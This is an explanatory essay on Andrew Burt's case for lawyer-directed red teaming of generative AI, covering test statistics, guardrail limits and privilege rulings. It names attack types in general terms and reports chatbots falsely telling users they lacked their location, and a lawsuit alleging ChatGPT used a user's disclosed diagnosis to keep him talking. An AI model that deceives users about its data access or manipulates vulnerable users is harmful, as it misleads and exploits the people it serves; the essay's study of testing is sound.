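# Andrew Burt on Red Teaming Generative AI and the Legal Case for It

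## What is red teaming, and why is it different for generative AI?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. Andrew Burt, a lawyer who specialises in the risks of AI, argues that companies should do this to their own generative models, which produce text, images, audio or code instead of a fixed decision or score. He thinks the attacks should follow a plan that starts from the harms most likely to get the company sued.

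Burt (2024) made this case in *How to Red Team a Gen AI Model*, which Harvard Business Review published online on 4 January 2024. A library database also lists the article under October of that year. It covers what red teaming is, who inside a company should take part, which harms the team should try to provoke, and how people and software carry out the attacks. It ends with documentation and legal privilege, which keeps confidential legal communications from an opponent in a lawsuit. The discussion of its content below relies on the library abstract and on Burt's own summary, which the law firm ZwillGen now hosts as *How to Red Team Generative AI* (2024).

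### Burt and his firms

Burt was special adviser for policy to the head of the FBI's Cyber Division, according to ZwillGen's profile *Andrew Burt*. He then spent six years as chief legal officer of the software company Immuta, where he led a group of lawyers who automated compliance rules for data scientists. In 2019 he and Patrick Hall founded a law firm that took only AI work, first called bnh.ai and later Luminos.Law. Burt (2026) recalls in *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package* that the firm's premise was the need to combine deep legal and technical expertise. Lawyers and data scientists did not work together easily. In *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence*, Vanian's (2021) profile of the firm for Fortune, Burt repeated Hall's remark that lawyers feel accomplished after sitting in a room and talking, while data scientists feel the same meeting wasted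 their time because nobody wrote any code.

The firm's software became a separate company, Luminos.AI. The software needed outside capital, which law firms cannot accept, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Burt dates the company's founding to 2023, while Andrews, in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*, puts the spin-off in spring 2024. ZwillGen completed its purchase of the law firm on 31 December 2024. On 8 January, ZwillGen (2025) announced that the group would form an AI Division for red team testing and audits. Burt now runs Luminos.AI and advises ZwillGen, so he has a commercial interest in companies taking his advice. A ZwillGen affiliate has also invested in Luminos.AI.

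### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red team units, and the Army began to train officers to question the assumptions behind a plan, a kind of red teaming that doesn't require breaking into anything.

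Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. Later teams also sent fake emails to employees and tried to get past door locks. Feffer and colleagues cite a 2000 warning from two security researchers, Wood and Duggan, that red teaming "is not an audit" and that people who mistake it for one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. This warning poses a small problem for Burt, who wants lawyers involved.

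Microsoft began red teaming AI in 2019 and turned to generative systems in 2022 (Microsoft, 2024). ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red teaming exercise. A 2023 White House executive order mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Burt's summary also starts with this growing interest, saying that governments were scrambling for a way to govern generative AI and had settled on red teaming.

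### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a credit model

A model that decides on loan applications takes in a fixed set of fields for each application and returns one decision. A tester can run ten thousand old applications through the model, count how often it approves men and women, and compare the two rates with whatever threshold the law uses. Luminos.AI sells a bias calculator built on the language of legal precedent, and Burt told IAPP that companies should treat legal thresholds as the minimum for such testing. Hiring software works in much the same way. Its maker can still be sued, as the software company Workday was, but the two sides have a decision to argue about.

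A chatbot has no fixed list of outputs. A customer can ask a bank's chatbot about mortgages or divorce, or request a poem about the chief executive, and it will answer each time. Someone then has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. Products also differ considerably in how they are built. Microsoft's team found standalone applications and features inside older software, with text, audio, images or video as inputs and outputs, so testing for violent content in a browser chat window covers only one type of harm in one part of one product.

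The answers also change from one attempt to the next. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then, in most products, picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. Microsoft's team contrasts this with traditional software, where the same attack usually gives much the same result every time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how this randomness affects refusals by giving 876 harmful requests to four open models, each request under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Another AI model labeled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got different labels on different runs. Some variation remained even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word.

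Copyright requests were by far the least stable. Larsen counted a request as unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 answers fell into the same category. By that measure, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the self-harm requests. This matters for anyone who plans tests around lawsuits, because copyright is an obvious source of them and a single clean answer to a copyright request proves very little. The labels also depend somewhat on which AI judge assigns them. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, the share of requests with changing labels was 32% under one judge and 27% under another. The models were also small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to the large commercial systems that most companies buy.

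Then there is the sheer number of things a user could type. In ZwillGen's *A Guide to Red Teaming GenAI, Part 1* (2024), the firm's lawyers write that the attack surface, meaning all the ways in which someone could make the system fail, is too large for anyone to assess every vulnerability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts numbers on the problem. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a harm turns up at some rate p or at only half that rate. If n independent prompts all come back clean, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

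((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

The smaller this number, the stronger the evidence from a clean result. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts. For a harm that appears once in a hundred answers, 520 clean results multiply the odds by about 0.07, which is strong evidence of safety. For a harm that appears once in a thousand answers, they multiply the odds by 0.77. At one in a hundred thousand, the figure is above 0.99, so the tester has learned almost nothing. Halving the odds takes 138 clean prompts for the most common of these harms and about 139,000 for the rarest. Yet a chatbot that gives a million answers a day would produce the rarest harm about ten times a day.

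By Kaur's calculation, long lists of undirected prompts provide the weakest evidence. A focused attack can provide much stronger evidence if it works far more often on an unsafe system than on a safe one. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failed attempt then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts do for a harm with a rate of one in a thousand. The rates are invented, but the reasoning supports what ZwillGen recommends for practical reasons, which is to rank the foreseeable harms first and then target the worst of them. The firm calls these targets degradation objectives.

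Many of those harms are not software bugs in the usual sense. ZwillGen gives the example of a model that offers users directions to the nearest McDonald's, although its interface states that it has no access to their location. The company has made a false statement to its customers and may also have a privacy problem, even though nothing crashed and no hacker broke in. Biased text and invented facts can occur in the same way. Microsoft's team therefore looks for such failures and security holes at the same time, whereas tests of older software mostly dealt with security.

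AI failures are also harder to repair. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that an ordinary vulnerability tends to come from an isolated mistake, such as a failure to check user input, and that a small code change often fixes it. An AI failure may have no identifiable cause in the model and no known fix. Researchers have studied one type, images altered to fool a classifier, for over a decade with little progress. Some ordinary security flaws can't be fully patched either, such as the Spectre weakness in processors. Engineers deal with those by adding layers of protection around the weak part, and Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI.

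### One term for many activities

Feffer and colleagues object that "red teaming" has no settled meaning. They reviewed 104 research papers and six public cases, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the DEF CON event. The exercises differed in purpose, target, participants, resources, methods and what happened afterwards. In some cases, crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to provoke. Two developers, by contrast, reported six or seven months of testing before release. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only half of the cases came with public examples of what the testers found.

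Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of safety that reassures regulators without fixing much. They still want companies to use it alongside other evaluations, and in all six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They relied on what companies chose to disclose about models from 2021 to 2023, so there may have been better practice that went undisclosed.

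Work from 2025 suggests that the confusion outlasted those models. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), a tester at an outsourcing firm described the job as simulating hackers, while a risk manager compared it to content moderation. Microsoft's team acknowledged in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that many questions remain about how to run the exercises and that there is healthy scepticism about whether they work. The lack of a common method also makes systems harder to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a lower attack success rate often doesn't show that one system is safer than another, because the two rates measure different things. The standards bodies ISO/IEC registered a project in April 2025 to write common definitions and planning methods.

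Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teams have become too absorbed in tricking individual models and no longer question the whole plan, as red teams once did. They want red teaming at every stage of a system's life, beginning with whether the problem needs AI at all. They also want legal and risk staff to take part, and Burt would agree with them on that. Sinha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 review, would make AI red teaming part of the older discipline of cybersecurity. In the research literature they compared, AI red teams reported no pre-engagement stage, when a security team agrees on its targets and rules before it starts.

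Burt's plan would fill that gap, and it answers much of what Feffer and colleagues say. It requires a team to write down which liability it is looking for, so the team cannot be vague about its purpose. Burt also ties the amount of testing to the system's risk and often wants outside testers for riskier systems, which addresses much of the variation in setting. ZwillGen tests base models, finished products and vendors' tools, so a plan has to specify which of these the team is attacking.

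Burt's plan covers less of what a company should do with the results. He wants them reported in a clear, standard form that engineers can understand, but his summary sets no level of risk at which a company should hold a product back. Feffer and colleagues drew up questions for red teams to answer before, during and after the exercise, including what level of risk is acceptable (before) and who is in charge of the fix (after). They also want companies to tell the public which significant risks the team knowingly left untested. In his summary, Burt advertises that the firm can do the work under legal privilege, which works against such disclosure.

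*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report based on 26 interviews and three public events, raises the question of whose interests the testing protects and who gets to define bad behaviour. The answer in Burt's method is fairly clear. ZwillGen's guide ranks harms by what they could do to the business, its customers and its legal position, and it allows for reputational damage. Harms to people who are neither owners nor customers, such as a stranger the chatbot defames, make the list mainly if those people could sue or embarrass the company.

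## How does Burt say a company should test a model, and what does that testing miss?

Burt first assesses how risky a system is, which determines how much testing it gets and whether outsiders take part. His summary on ZwillGen's website gives no scale for rating the risk, but he explained what he would look at in a later podcast with the privacy consultancy Red Clover Advisors. Burt thinks most of the risk comes from how a company uses a model, whereas companies tend to review the model itself, for example Anthropic's Claude, by reading the vendor's contract and documentation. The risk is small when a developer gets coding help in a closed test environment and checks the results, but much larger when a company's AI agent emails people outside the company, even with the same model. Burt also considers whether customers or only employees will use the system.

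The next step is liability analysis. Lawyers work out which laws apply to this use of the model and what model behavior would violate them. Their answers become the degradation objectives, and ZwillGen's lawyers say that red teaming works better when these are more precise. A tester told to try to make the model recommend lower salaries to women than to men with the same experience has more to go on than one told to "check for bias."

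The firm wants lawyers, data scientists, project managers, procurement staff and the business units that will use the system to draw up the ranked list of harms together. Nobody in that group represents the system's users, although the business units presumably know something about them. Interviews with 17 practitioners in China for *Organization Matters* suggest this gap is common. Few of the red teamers drew on user research to decide which harms to look for. When asked whom they were protecting, they gave answers ranging from teenagers to "only consumers" of the company's own shopping platform. One team at a social media company divided a list of keywords among its four members and discussed nothing beyond it. A ranked list of harms has the same weakness if the people who write it have never watched anyone use the product.

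### The main objectives

In June 2024, ZwillGen's lawyers published the objectives they most often prioritize with clients, and copyright came up twice. A model may reproduce part of an article or a competitor's marketing images, and the lawyers admitted that the law had not settled how much similarity is too much, or even whether one or two copied sentences are allowed. A red team can therefore show how close the model gets to the original and how often, but a lawyer has to judge whether that is too close. The team also has to repeat each request many times, because copyright refusals varied more than any others in Larsen's experiments.

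The other copyright problem is the training data. If a company has decided to keep certain datasets out of its model, a red team can look for traces of them in the model's behaviour to check whether they were kept out.

Personal data causes trouble in the same two places, a model's outputs and its training data. For outputs, ZwillGen gives the example of a popular South Korean chatbot that its operator shut down after it exposed sensitive personal information in conversations. For training data, the example is a 2021 case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, forced a company to stop using a model trained on personal data without consent. Filtering a model's outputs may prevent a leak, but it doesn't satisfy an order to give up the whole model.

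The lawyers write that bias is a large enough subject to fill a book, so each company has to pick the fairness problems that matter most for its product. They cite the audit of the language model RoBERTa that they did with In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, as one of the few public examples of such work.

To check for unfair or deceptive practices, the team collects the company's privacy policy, marketing and on-screen text, then tests whether the product behaves as they describe. A chatbot that lets people believe it is human could fail this test, and so could one that performs worse than advertised. ZwillGen adds reputational damage and invented facts to the list of risks, partly because incidents that broke no particular law have still drawn the FTC's attention.

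Testers attack the system only after this. The attacks in Burt's article include code injection and "content exhaustion". Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, three lawyers from Burt's former firm, explain these in general terms in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. They write that testers may overwhelm a system with content, insert malicious code or find creative ways to word a request. The testers organise their inputs by topic, so that each series of attempts serves one objective.

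Burt tells companies to "Document, document, document." He argues that without a standard form, the red team struggles to understand its own results, and the engineers who have to act on them struggle even more. The record needs to include how many times the team tried each prompt and how many times the system failed, since the same prompt can produce different answers. Such records can also help an opponent in court, which is one reason Burt wants lawyers to direct the work. The developers then fix what the team found, usually by adding safeguards. ZwillGen's lawyers already said in 2024 that testing must continue once the system is in use.

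### A chatbot that knows where its user is

One of Burt's own cases resembles ZwillGen's McDonald's example and shows the whole sequence. *AI Guardrails Are Not Enough* (Posniewski, Maietta and Burt, 2026) describes a system that told users it had no access to personal information such as their precise location. When a user asked for directions to a nearby chain restaurant, the system gave detailed instructions from a starting point it had inferred from the user's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and often reveals roughly where it is.

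The degradation objective is that the chatbot uses the location of someone who has not shared it. Testers can check for this without trickery by asking for directions to the nearest restaurant without mentioning where they are. They repeat the request from several cities because a language model can also make up a starting point. If the directions start in the right city every time, the system is getting the location from somewhere, but if they start in the same place wherever the tester is, the model is probably making up the location.

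If the directions do change with the testers' location, the finding is recorded next to the exact words of the company's disclosure, and the lawyers have a theory of deception. Under US consumer law, a company can deceive customers without meaning to, if its statement would mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to them. The company would have some room to argue, because an IP address usually gives an approximate location and the disclosure seems to have been about precise location. But a user who gets detailed directions from their own neighbourhood is unlikely to care much about that distinction.

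The company can fix the problem by keeping the location away from the model, asking the user's permission or correcting the disclosure. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, had a similar problem in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot told a user it didn't know their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Its instructions were not to mention the user's location unless this was particularly relevant, which only makes sense if it had the location. Snap replied in *An Explainer* (2023) that My AI could see a location only if the user had already shared it with Snapchat. Snap then made the chatbot clearer about when it knew a user's location. This corrected the false statement but didn't change the chatbot's access to the location. Testers should ask for the restaurant again after any fix.

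### How Microsoft's approach differs

Microsoft's red team published eight lessons from testing more than 100 products in January 2025. Much of its approach resembles Burt's. The team also starts with what a system can do and where people will use it, and considers the possible harm before choosing an attack. It uses software to send prompts in bulk and relies on people for judgements that require specialist knowledge, familiarity with a culture or a sense of how an upset user would take an answer.

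Burt and Microsoft's testers differ on which harms are worth finding. Microsoft's testers describe each case by the system, the person they are imitating, the techniques they used, the weakness they found and the impact. The impact can be a security breach or a harm to people, and the testers don't have to tie it to a law. For example, they have tested how a chatbot responds to users in distress. Under Burt's method, a company would run that test only if it saw a risk of a lawsuit or bad press.

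That risk has since become real. The newsletter Gradient Flow reports, in *What Workday, OpenAI, and a German court have in common*, that a man in California is suing OpenAI. He argues that ChatGPT used his bipolar diagnosis, which he had disclosed to it, to keep him talking when it should have steered him toward help. A company that had waited for a legal precedent would have tested for this too late. Burt expects lawyers to foresee liability as well as look up precedents, so a good one might have caught the problem. But people usually suffer a new kind of harm before anyone sues over it, and a company using Microsoft's approach can test for that harm without waiting for a lawsuit.

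Burt's approach does make it easier to set priorities. Microsoft's team found that harms such as bias are widespread and hard to measure, and a long list of moderate harms is difficult to rank. The prospect of a particular lawsuit gives a company a reason to fix one of them first, and a product manager in a hurry will probably listen to that argument.

Microsoft's team also warns against treating red teaming as a benchmark, a fixed set of tests with a score. Benchmarks are good for comparing models but cover only harms that someone has already thought of. Microsoft's testers may imitate a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm. Both points are relevant to Burt's more recent arguments.

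### What red teaming and guardrails leave out

By 2026 Burt was warning companies not to rely on red teaming. He told Red Clover Advisors that legal and privacy staff often say their data scientists do red teaming and have safeguards, "so we're fine". Burt called this "terrible, bad, bad, bad". He said red teaming is important, but it shows how a system behaves at the outer limits, when someone is trying to break it. Testers pay much less attention to the large majority of users, who act in good faith. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski go further in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, saying that red teaming misses most of the risks in typical use.

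Invented figures show how this could be true. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations. If 1% of them are hostile and 5% of those go wrong, there are 500 failures. The other 99% are ordinary, and if only 0.1% of those go wrong, there are 990 more. Ordinary conversations would then account for about two thirds of all failures, even though each hostile conversation is 50 times as likely to fail.

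The same figures show why a company might not notice. A red team that tried 500 hostile conversations would expect 25 failures and would have plenty to report. Kaur's point about rare harms applies to ordinary conversations, because a team that tried 500 of them would more likely than not find no failures.

But the conclusion depends on the rates. If fewer than about 0.05% of ordinary conversations went wrong, hostile users would cause more failures. Counting failures also ignores differences in how much damage they do. If a failure caused by a hostile user did twice as much damage as an ordinary one, perhaps because it exposed other customers' data, the hostile conversations would do slightly more harm in total. Burt has not published measured rates for any real system. In the podcast he seemed to say that red teaming and safeguards together cover "like 90 or 80%", which is hard to reconcile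 with the claim that both miss most of what matters.

In 2024, Burt's firm listed the location example as a target for red teams. The user in that example just wants lunch and isn't malicious. Burt now uses "red teaming" for tests with malicious input, and a team that kept to this definition could miss the problem. A team that followed the firm's 2024 guide, or imitated harmless users as Microsoft's testers do, would look for it. So part of the gap comes from a narrower use of the term. The rest is mainly a problem of volume, since people can't run enough ordinary conversations by hand to find rare failures.

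Burt's case against relying on guardrails is stronger. These filters run every time someone uses the system, so they have to be fast and cheap to run. In *LuminosAI Launches Monitors to Continuously Test for AI Legal Risk* (2026), Burt says companies' safeguards were "optimized for latency, not legal defensibility", where latency is the delay before an answer. Posniewski and colleagues describe the usual types, some of which screen for categories such as hate speech and violence, while others block listed words, banned topics or patterns such as Social Security numbers. Directions to a restaurant contain none of these, and neither does a polite interview question that an employer may not legally ask.

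More elaborate guardrails have gaps too. One type checks that an answer comes from an approved set of documents. Posniewski and colleagues worked on a system that gave consumers advice from such a set, and they found many conversations in which the user's circumstances made the advice wrong and potentially dangerous. The guardrail allowed the advice because it was in the documents. Another type translates a company's policy into formal logic and checks answers against it. Posniewski and colleagues consider this type the most technically promising, but someone has to redo the translation whenever the policy changes, and company policies rarely match the law closely.

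### Continuous testing against written rules

Burt says companies should test for ordinary failures automatically and keep doing so after launch. He told Red Clover Advisors that a few lawyers can't check hundreds or thousands of AI systems by writing memos. Privacy staff who once had six months' notice of their company's first generative system now tell him they get three weeks, or that AI agents are already in use.

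His company, now spelled LuminosAI, sells two products for this. One of them, Lighthouse, released in February 2026, tests a system against rules that lawyers have written. Burt (2026), in *The Future of AI Governance Is Here*, says Lighthouse can measure compliance with any legal risk that a person can phrase as "Do this" or "Don't do this". The company groups more than 100 such provisions into "constitutions" for particular uses. One for job interviews would cover, among other things, illegal questions, the use of protected characteristics such as race, and consent to recording. The software reports its results as a legal memo in plain English.

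According to LuminosAI's *Lighthouse for GenAI & Agentic AI*, the provisions also cover deceptive practices, so the location failure should fall within its scope. But because the directions alone look harmless, the software would need to check what the company had told its users and whether the user had mentioned a location earlier.

Monitors, which followed in May 2026, repeats the tests before and after launch. LuminosAI argues in *Monitors* that a system that was safe in March may create new legal risks by June because the vendor has updated the model, people have found new uses for it or the law has changed. This is a good reason to repeat the tests, but they can find the failures that worry Burt only if the test conversations resemble what customers really ask. The software also can't test for a provision that doesn't exist yet, the same limit that Microsoft's team saw in benchmarks.

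Posniewski and colleagues criticise guardrails for missing context and intent, and Lighthouse has a similar problem. Someone has to turn a legal standard such as "misleading to a reasonable person" into an instruction, which may leave out part of the standard. The company responds by splitting each risk into smaller parts. Burt (2026), in *Companies Aren't Getting AI Governance Wrong. They're Building the Wrong AI Evals*, argues that most automated tests put one broad question to one AI model, such as whether an answer is biased, and so miss real problems and raise false alarms. In Gradient Flow's example, a broad test would check whether an advertisement is manipulative. LuminosAI would ask separately about a fake countdown timer, a hidden renewal fee and a bait-and-switch price, and it would put these questions to several models, since some flag too much and others too little.

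An engineer can do more with "hidden fee" than with "possibly manipulative", so the results should be easier to use. Burt also says that false alarms and missed problems both decrease, which is less obvious. Suppose each of 20 narrow questions raises a false alarm 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, a harmless answer has a 33% chance of setting off at least one. Requiring two models to agree would cut that to about 0.8%, but if each model catches 90% of real problems, the pair would catch only 81%. These rates are invented too, and a clever design might do better than this simple one. LuminosAI keeps its techniques secret, so outsiders can't check his claim.

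Almost all the public evidence that the products work comes from LuminosAI, the company that sells them. Burt reports that early customers cut approvals from weeks to minutes, which shows that the software is fast but gives little evidence of how many harms it catches. LuminosAI presents its full argument in a July 2026 white paper, *A Practical Guide to AI Evals*, where it calls its method a requirement for anyone serious about AI risk, though not a replacement for red teaming or guardrails. Gradient Flow's editor, Ben Lorica, who read the paper and interviewed Burt, found the reasoning "pretty convincing" but noted that the paper contains no controlled study showing that the method beats simpler tests. Such a study would run red teaming, simple automated tests and Lighthouse on the same systems with known failures, and count what each one caught and how often it raised a false alarm. For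 now, LuminosAI offers quotes from unnamed customers, one of whom says that before launch the software flagged chatbot answers that would have been "genuinely harmful to a user."

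## Why have lawyers direct the testing?

Burt argues that lawyers should direct the testing because they can tell which outputs could get a company sued, and because their direction may keep the test results from an opponent in a lawsuit. In his summary on ZwillGen's website, he uses both arguments to promote the firm.

The value of legal knowledge is clearest when an answer looks harmless. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that New York City offered to business owners. When asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, the chatbot said no. The reply was clear and polite, so a tester looking for insults or violent content would have passed it, but a landlord who acted on it would have broken the city's law against discriminating by source of income.

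Jake Effoduh, a law professor in Toronto, noticed something similar at a red teaming exercise in 2023. In *Fit for Deployment?*, Effoduh recalls that the other testers concentrated on violent and biased outputs. When the model made a false statement about a living person, Effoduh thought about what that person would have to prove in a defamation claim. When the team extracted what looked like training data, Effoduh thought of the European right to have personal data erased. Without a lawyer, the team might have recorded both as just "problematic outputs". Effoduh is one lawyer arguing for more lawyers on red teams, but the recollection gives a fair idea of what legal training adds.

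The law firm DLA Piper, where Blair and colleagues work, sells a service called "legal red teaming" that is much like Burt's. Its lawyers list the areas of law that apply to a product, write prompts for each area and score the answers from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical risk). Blair and colleagues compare the prompting to questioning a reluctant witness, because the lawyer asks the same thing in several ways and follows up on weak answers. An AI model then writes thousands of variations on the prompts that worked. Another model, trained on the lawyers' scores and comments, grades the answers to these variations, and the lawyers check a sample of its grades.

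A year later, DLA Piper reported in *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) that it had tested a shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and doctors, among other products. Its lawyers still found legal problems more effectively than its automated attacks did, although they could cover far fewer conversations. The firm also found that technical teams often failed to foresee legal trouble, because a system can work as its engineers intended and still break a rule that applies where people use it. DLA Piper gave no figures for these findings, and it has a financial interest in them because it sells lawyers' time.

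These are good reasons to have a lawyer on the team, but they don't show that the lawyer should run it. A medical chatbot needs doctors on its testing team, and that doesn't mean a doctor should be in charge. Burt's argument for putting lawyers in charge is that they have "a lot of the institutional authority" to deal with AI risk, as he told Red Clover Advisors, though he admitted that he was biased because he is a lawyer. He described governance committees of fairly junior people who raise a problem with the head of product and lose the argument. At one company, 15 people had to approve the purchase of his software.

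Burt would put one or two executives in charge of AI, with a budget and the power to make others listen. His model is privacy, where companies appointed lawyers with technical knowledge as chief privacy officers. But he also said some companies had put their security staff in charge of AI instead. His argument is therefore mostly about the seniority of the person in charge, who need not be a lawyer.

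### The problem with writing things down

Privilege is the one benefit a company can't get without a lawyer. Eichen and colleagues point out that companies have a reason not to create the detailed records that good testing requires. Suppose testers find in March that a chatbot uses the location of people who never shared it, and the company launches in April without fixing the problem. If customers sue, their lawyers can demand the March report during discovery and use it to show that the company knew. A company that never tested its chatbot would have no such report to hand over, even though the chatbot would probably be worse.

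Attorney-client privilege removes some of this incentive. When Eichen and colleagues wrote in 2024, no court had ruled on whether it covers the red teaming of generative AI. They thought it would if a lawyer directed the tests in order to give advice about complying with the law and the company handled the results carefully, but they said there were "no guarantees".

Most courts would treat a communication as privileged if the company's primary purpose was to get legal advice, but not if it was business. Eichen and colleagues think a claim of privilege is strongest when a red team looks for breaches of particular laws, for example when it tests a hiring tool for bias so that lawyers can advise on discrimination law. The claim is weaker when the team tests general performance, and routinely adding a lawyer to such tests doesn't help and may weaken it further. Burt's degradation objectives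 suit this rule well because each one starts from a possible liability.

Eichen and colleagues therefore recommend two separate tracks of testing. One team checks how well the product works, and another, directed by a lawyer, looks for legal exposure. If the legal team needs outside testers, an outside law firm should hire them under a contract stating that their work will help the firm give legal advice. These testers should come from a different vendor than the one used for business testing, and the lawyers should document how they relied on the findings. Courts have accepted that a technical expert's work can be privileged when a lawyer needs it to understand the subject.

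The company also has to restrict the results to employees who need them to deal with the legal risks, and it should keep track of who they are. It can lose the protection if it shares the results with anyone outside the company, even a regulator.

According to Eichen and colleagues, courts are more likely to recognise privilege when a communication comes from outside lawyers than from the company's own. But relying on outside lawyers fits poorly with Burt's point about authority. They can't order a product team to delay a launch, so the company still needs an executive who can.

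### Target and Capital One

Eichen and colleagues take the two-track idea from a lawsuit over a data breach at the retailer Target. Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another under outside lawyers, who needed it to give legal advice. The court held that the lawyers' investigation was privileged because Target had kept the two apart.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, use Capital One's attempt to protect a single investigation to show how uncertain the protection is. In 2019 the bank discovered the theft of personal data belonging to 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day, and the two together hired the security company Mandiant to investigate at Debevoise's direction. According to the paper, Mandiant's report covered the timeline, the controls that had failed and how the bank should fix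 them. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing it.

Lawyers directed the work in both cases, so their direction can't explain the different results. Capital One had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work before the breach, and the new agreement covered much the same services. The bank first paid for the work from a retainer it had classed as a business expense. It also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. Target had a separate investigation for its business needs, but Capital One used a single report for both business and legal purposes.

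Capital One had relied on work-product protection, a related rule for material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A red team testing an unreleased chatbot usually doesn't expect a particular lawsuit, so it would have more trouble using this rule and would depend mainly on attorney-client privilege. Under either rule, courts look at who hired the experts, who supervised and paid them, what they wrote and who received it. Schwarcz and colleagues list eight such factors, and lawyers who plan around them still sometimes lose.

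### Rulings on AI tests since 2024

Courts have since ruled on several kinds of AI testing, but none of the rulings below concerns a lawyer-led red team attacking a generative model. The closest is a ruling against OpenAI in a copyright case in New York. OpenAI wanted to withhold a spreadsheet in which employees described and evaluated prompts and ChatGPT's answers. The company said its in-house lawyers had asked for the spreadsheet to help with copyright compliance, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

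In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decided that the spreadsheet was a business document. The lawyer Phil Favro explains the reasons in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*. The spreadsheet had no label marking it as privileged or confidential and no comments from a lawyer, although two entries suggested contacting one. OpenAI had also set up a Slack channel for legal advice at its general counsel's direction, but the judge assessed the messages one by one and refused to protect the whole channel. Some messages that recorded actual legal advice stayed privileged. The judge rejected OpenAI's privilege claims for most of the disputed documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

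Workday did better in May 2026, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco refused to make it hand over the data, code and results from its bias tests. Job applicants who say its screening software discriminates by race, age and disability had demanded them. Three employment lawyers report that she refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data themselves, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

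The applicants argued that data and code are facts, which privilege doesn't cover, and that a company can't change this by putting a lawyer in charge of a data file. The judge relied on an older case that distinguishes raw data from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it, since those choices can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* reports that a district judge left the decision in place on 24 June. The applicants did obtain Workday's reports to federal agencies about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring.

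Favro, in *AI Governance* (2026), attributes the different outcomes to how much the lawyers did. At OpenAI they did little or nothing to make the spreadsheet, while at Workday they guided the whole process. Burt's plan looks good by this standard, since lawyers decide what the red team will look for. But he also wants results in a standard form that engineers can use, and a table of prompts, answers and failure counts would look a lot like OpenAI's spreadsheet. To improve their chances, the lawyers would also have to explain what each finding means legally, as Eichen and colleagues recommend.

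The Workday decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns software that scores job applicants. Houston Harbaugh also warns that rules requiring regular bias audits will make it easier for opponents to argue that such tests are ordinary business. The same argument could be a problem for the continuous automated testing that Burt now recommends. Courts don't protect routine work just because a lawyer took part, and tests that run on every system all year look fairly routine.

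Meanwhile, the people suing can do their own testing in private. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), lawyers for a group of authors prompted ChatGPT while looking for evidence that OpenAI had used their clients' books. A magistrate judge ordered them to hand over the attempts that found nothing, but a district judge reversed the order, according to McGuireWoods (2024). The lawyers had to share only the prompts they relied on in their complaint. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) explains that the district judge saw the prompts as a product of the lawyers' opinions about how to question the system. In 2025 another judge in the same court took a similar view of prompts that music publishers had used to investigate Anthropic.

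So an opponent can attack a public chatbot and may find the same failure the company's red team found. Eichen and colleagues stress that privilege doesn't shield the underlying facts from discovery, even when employees learned them only from a privileged report. In the location example, the company might be able to withhold the March report and its lawyers' advice, but an engineer asked under oath whether the chatbot could see customers' locations would have to answer truthfully.

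### What the secrecy costs

The main objection to putting lawyers in charge is that a company may guard its findings so closely that it fails to learn from them. In more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others, Schwarcz and colleagues found that this happens in cybersecurity, where lawyers often run the response to a breach.

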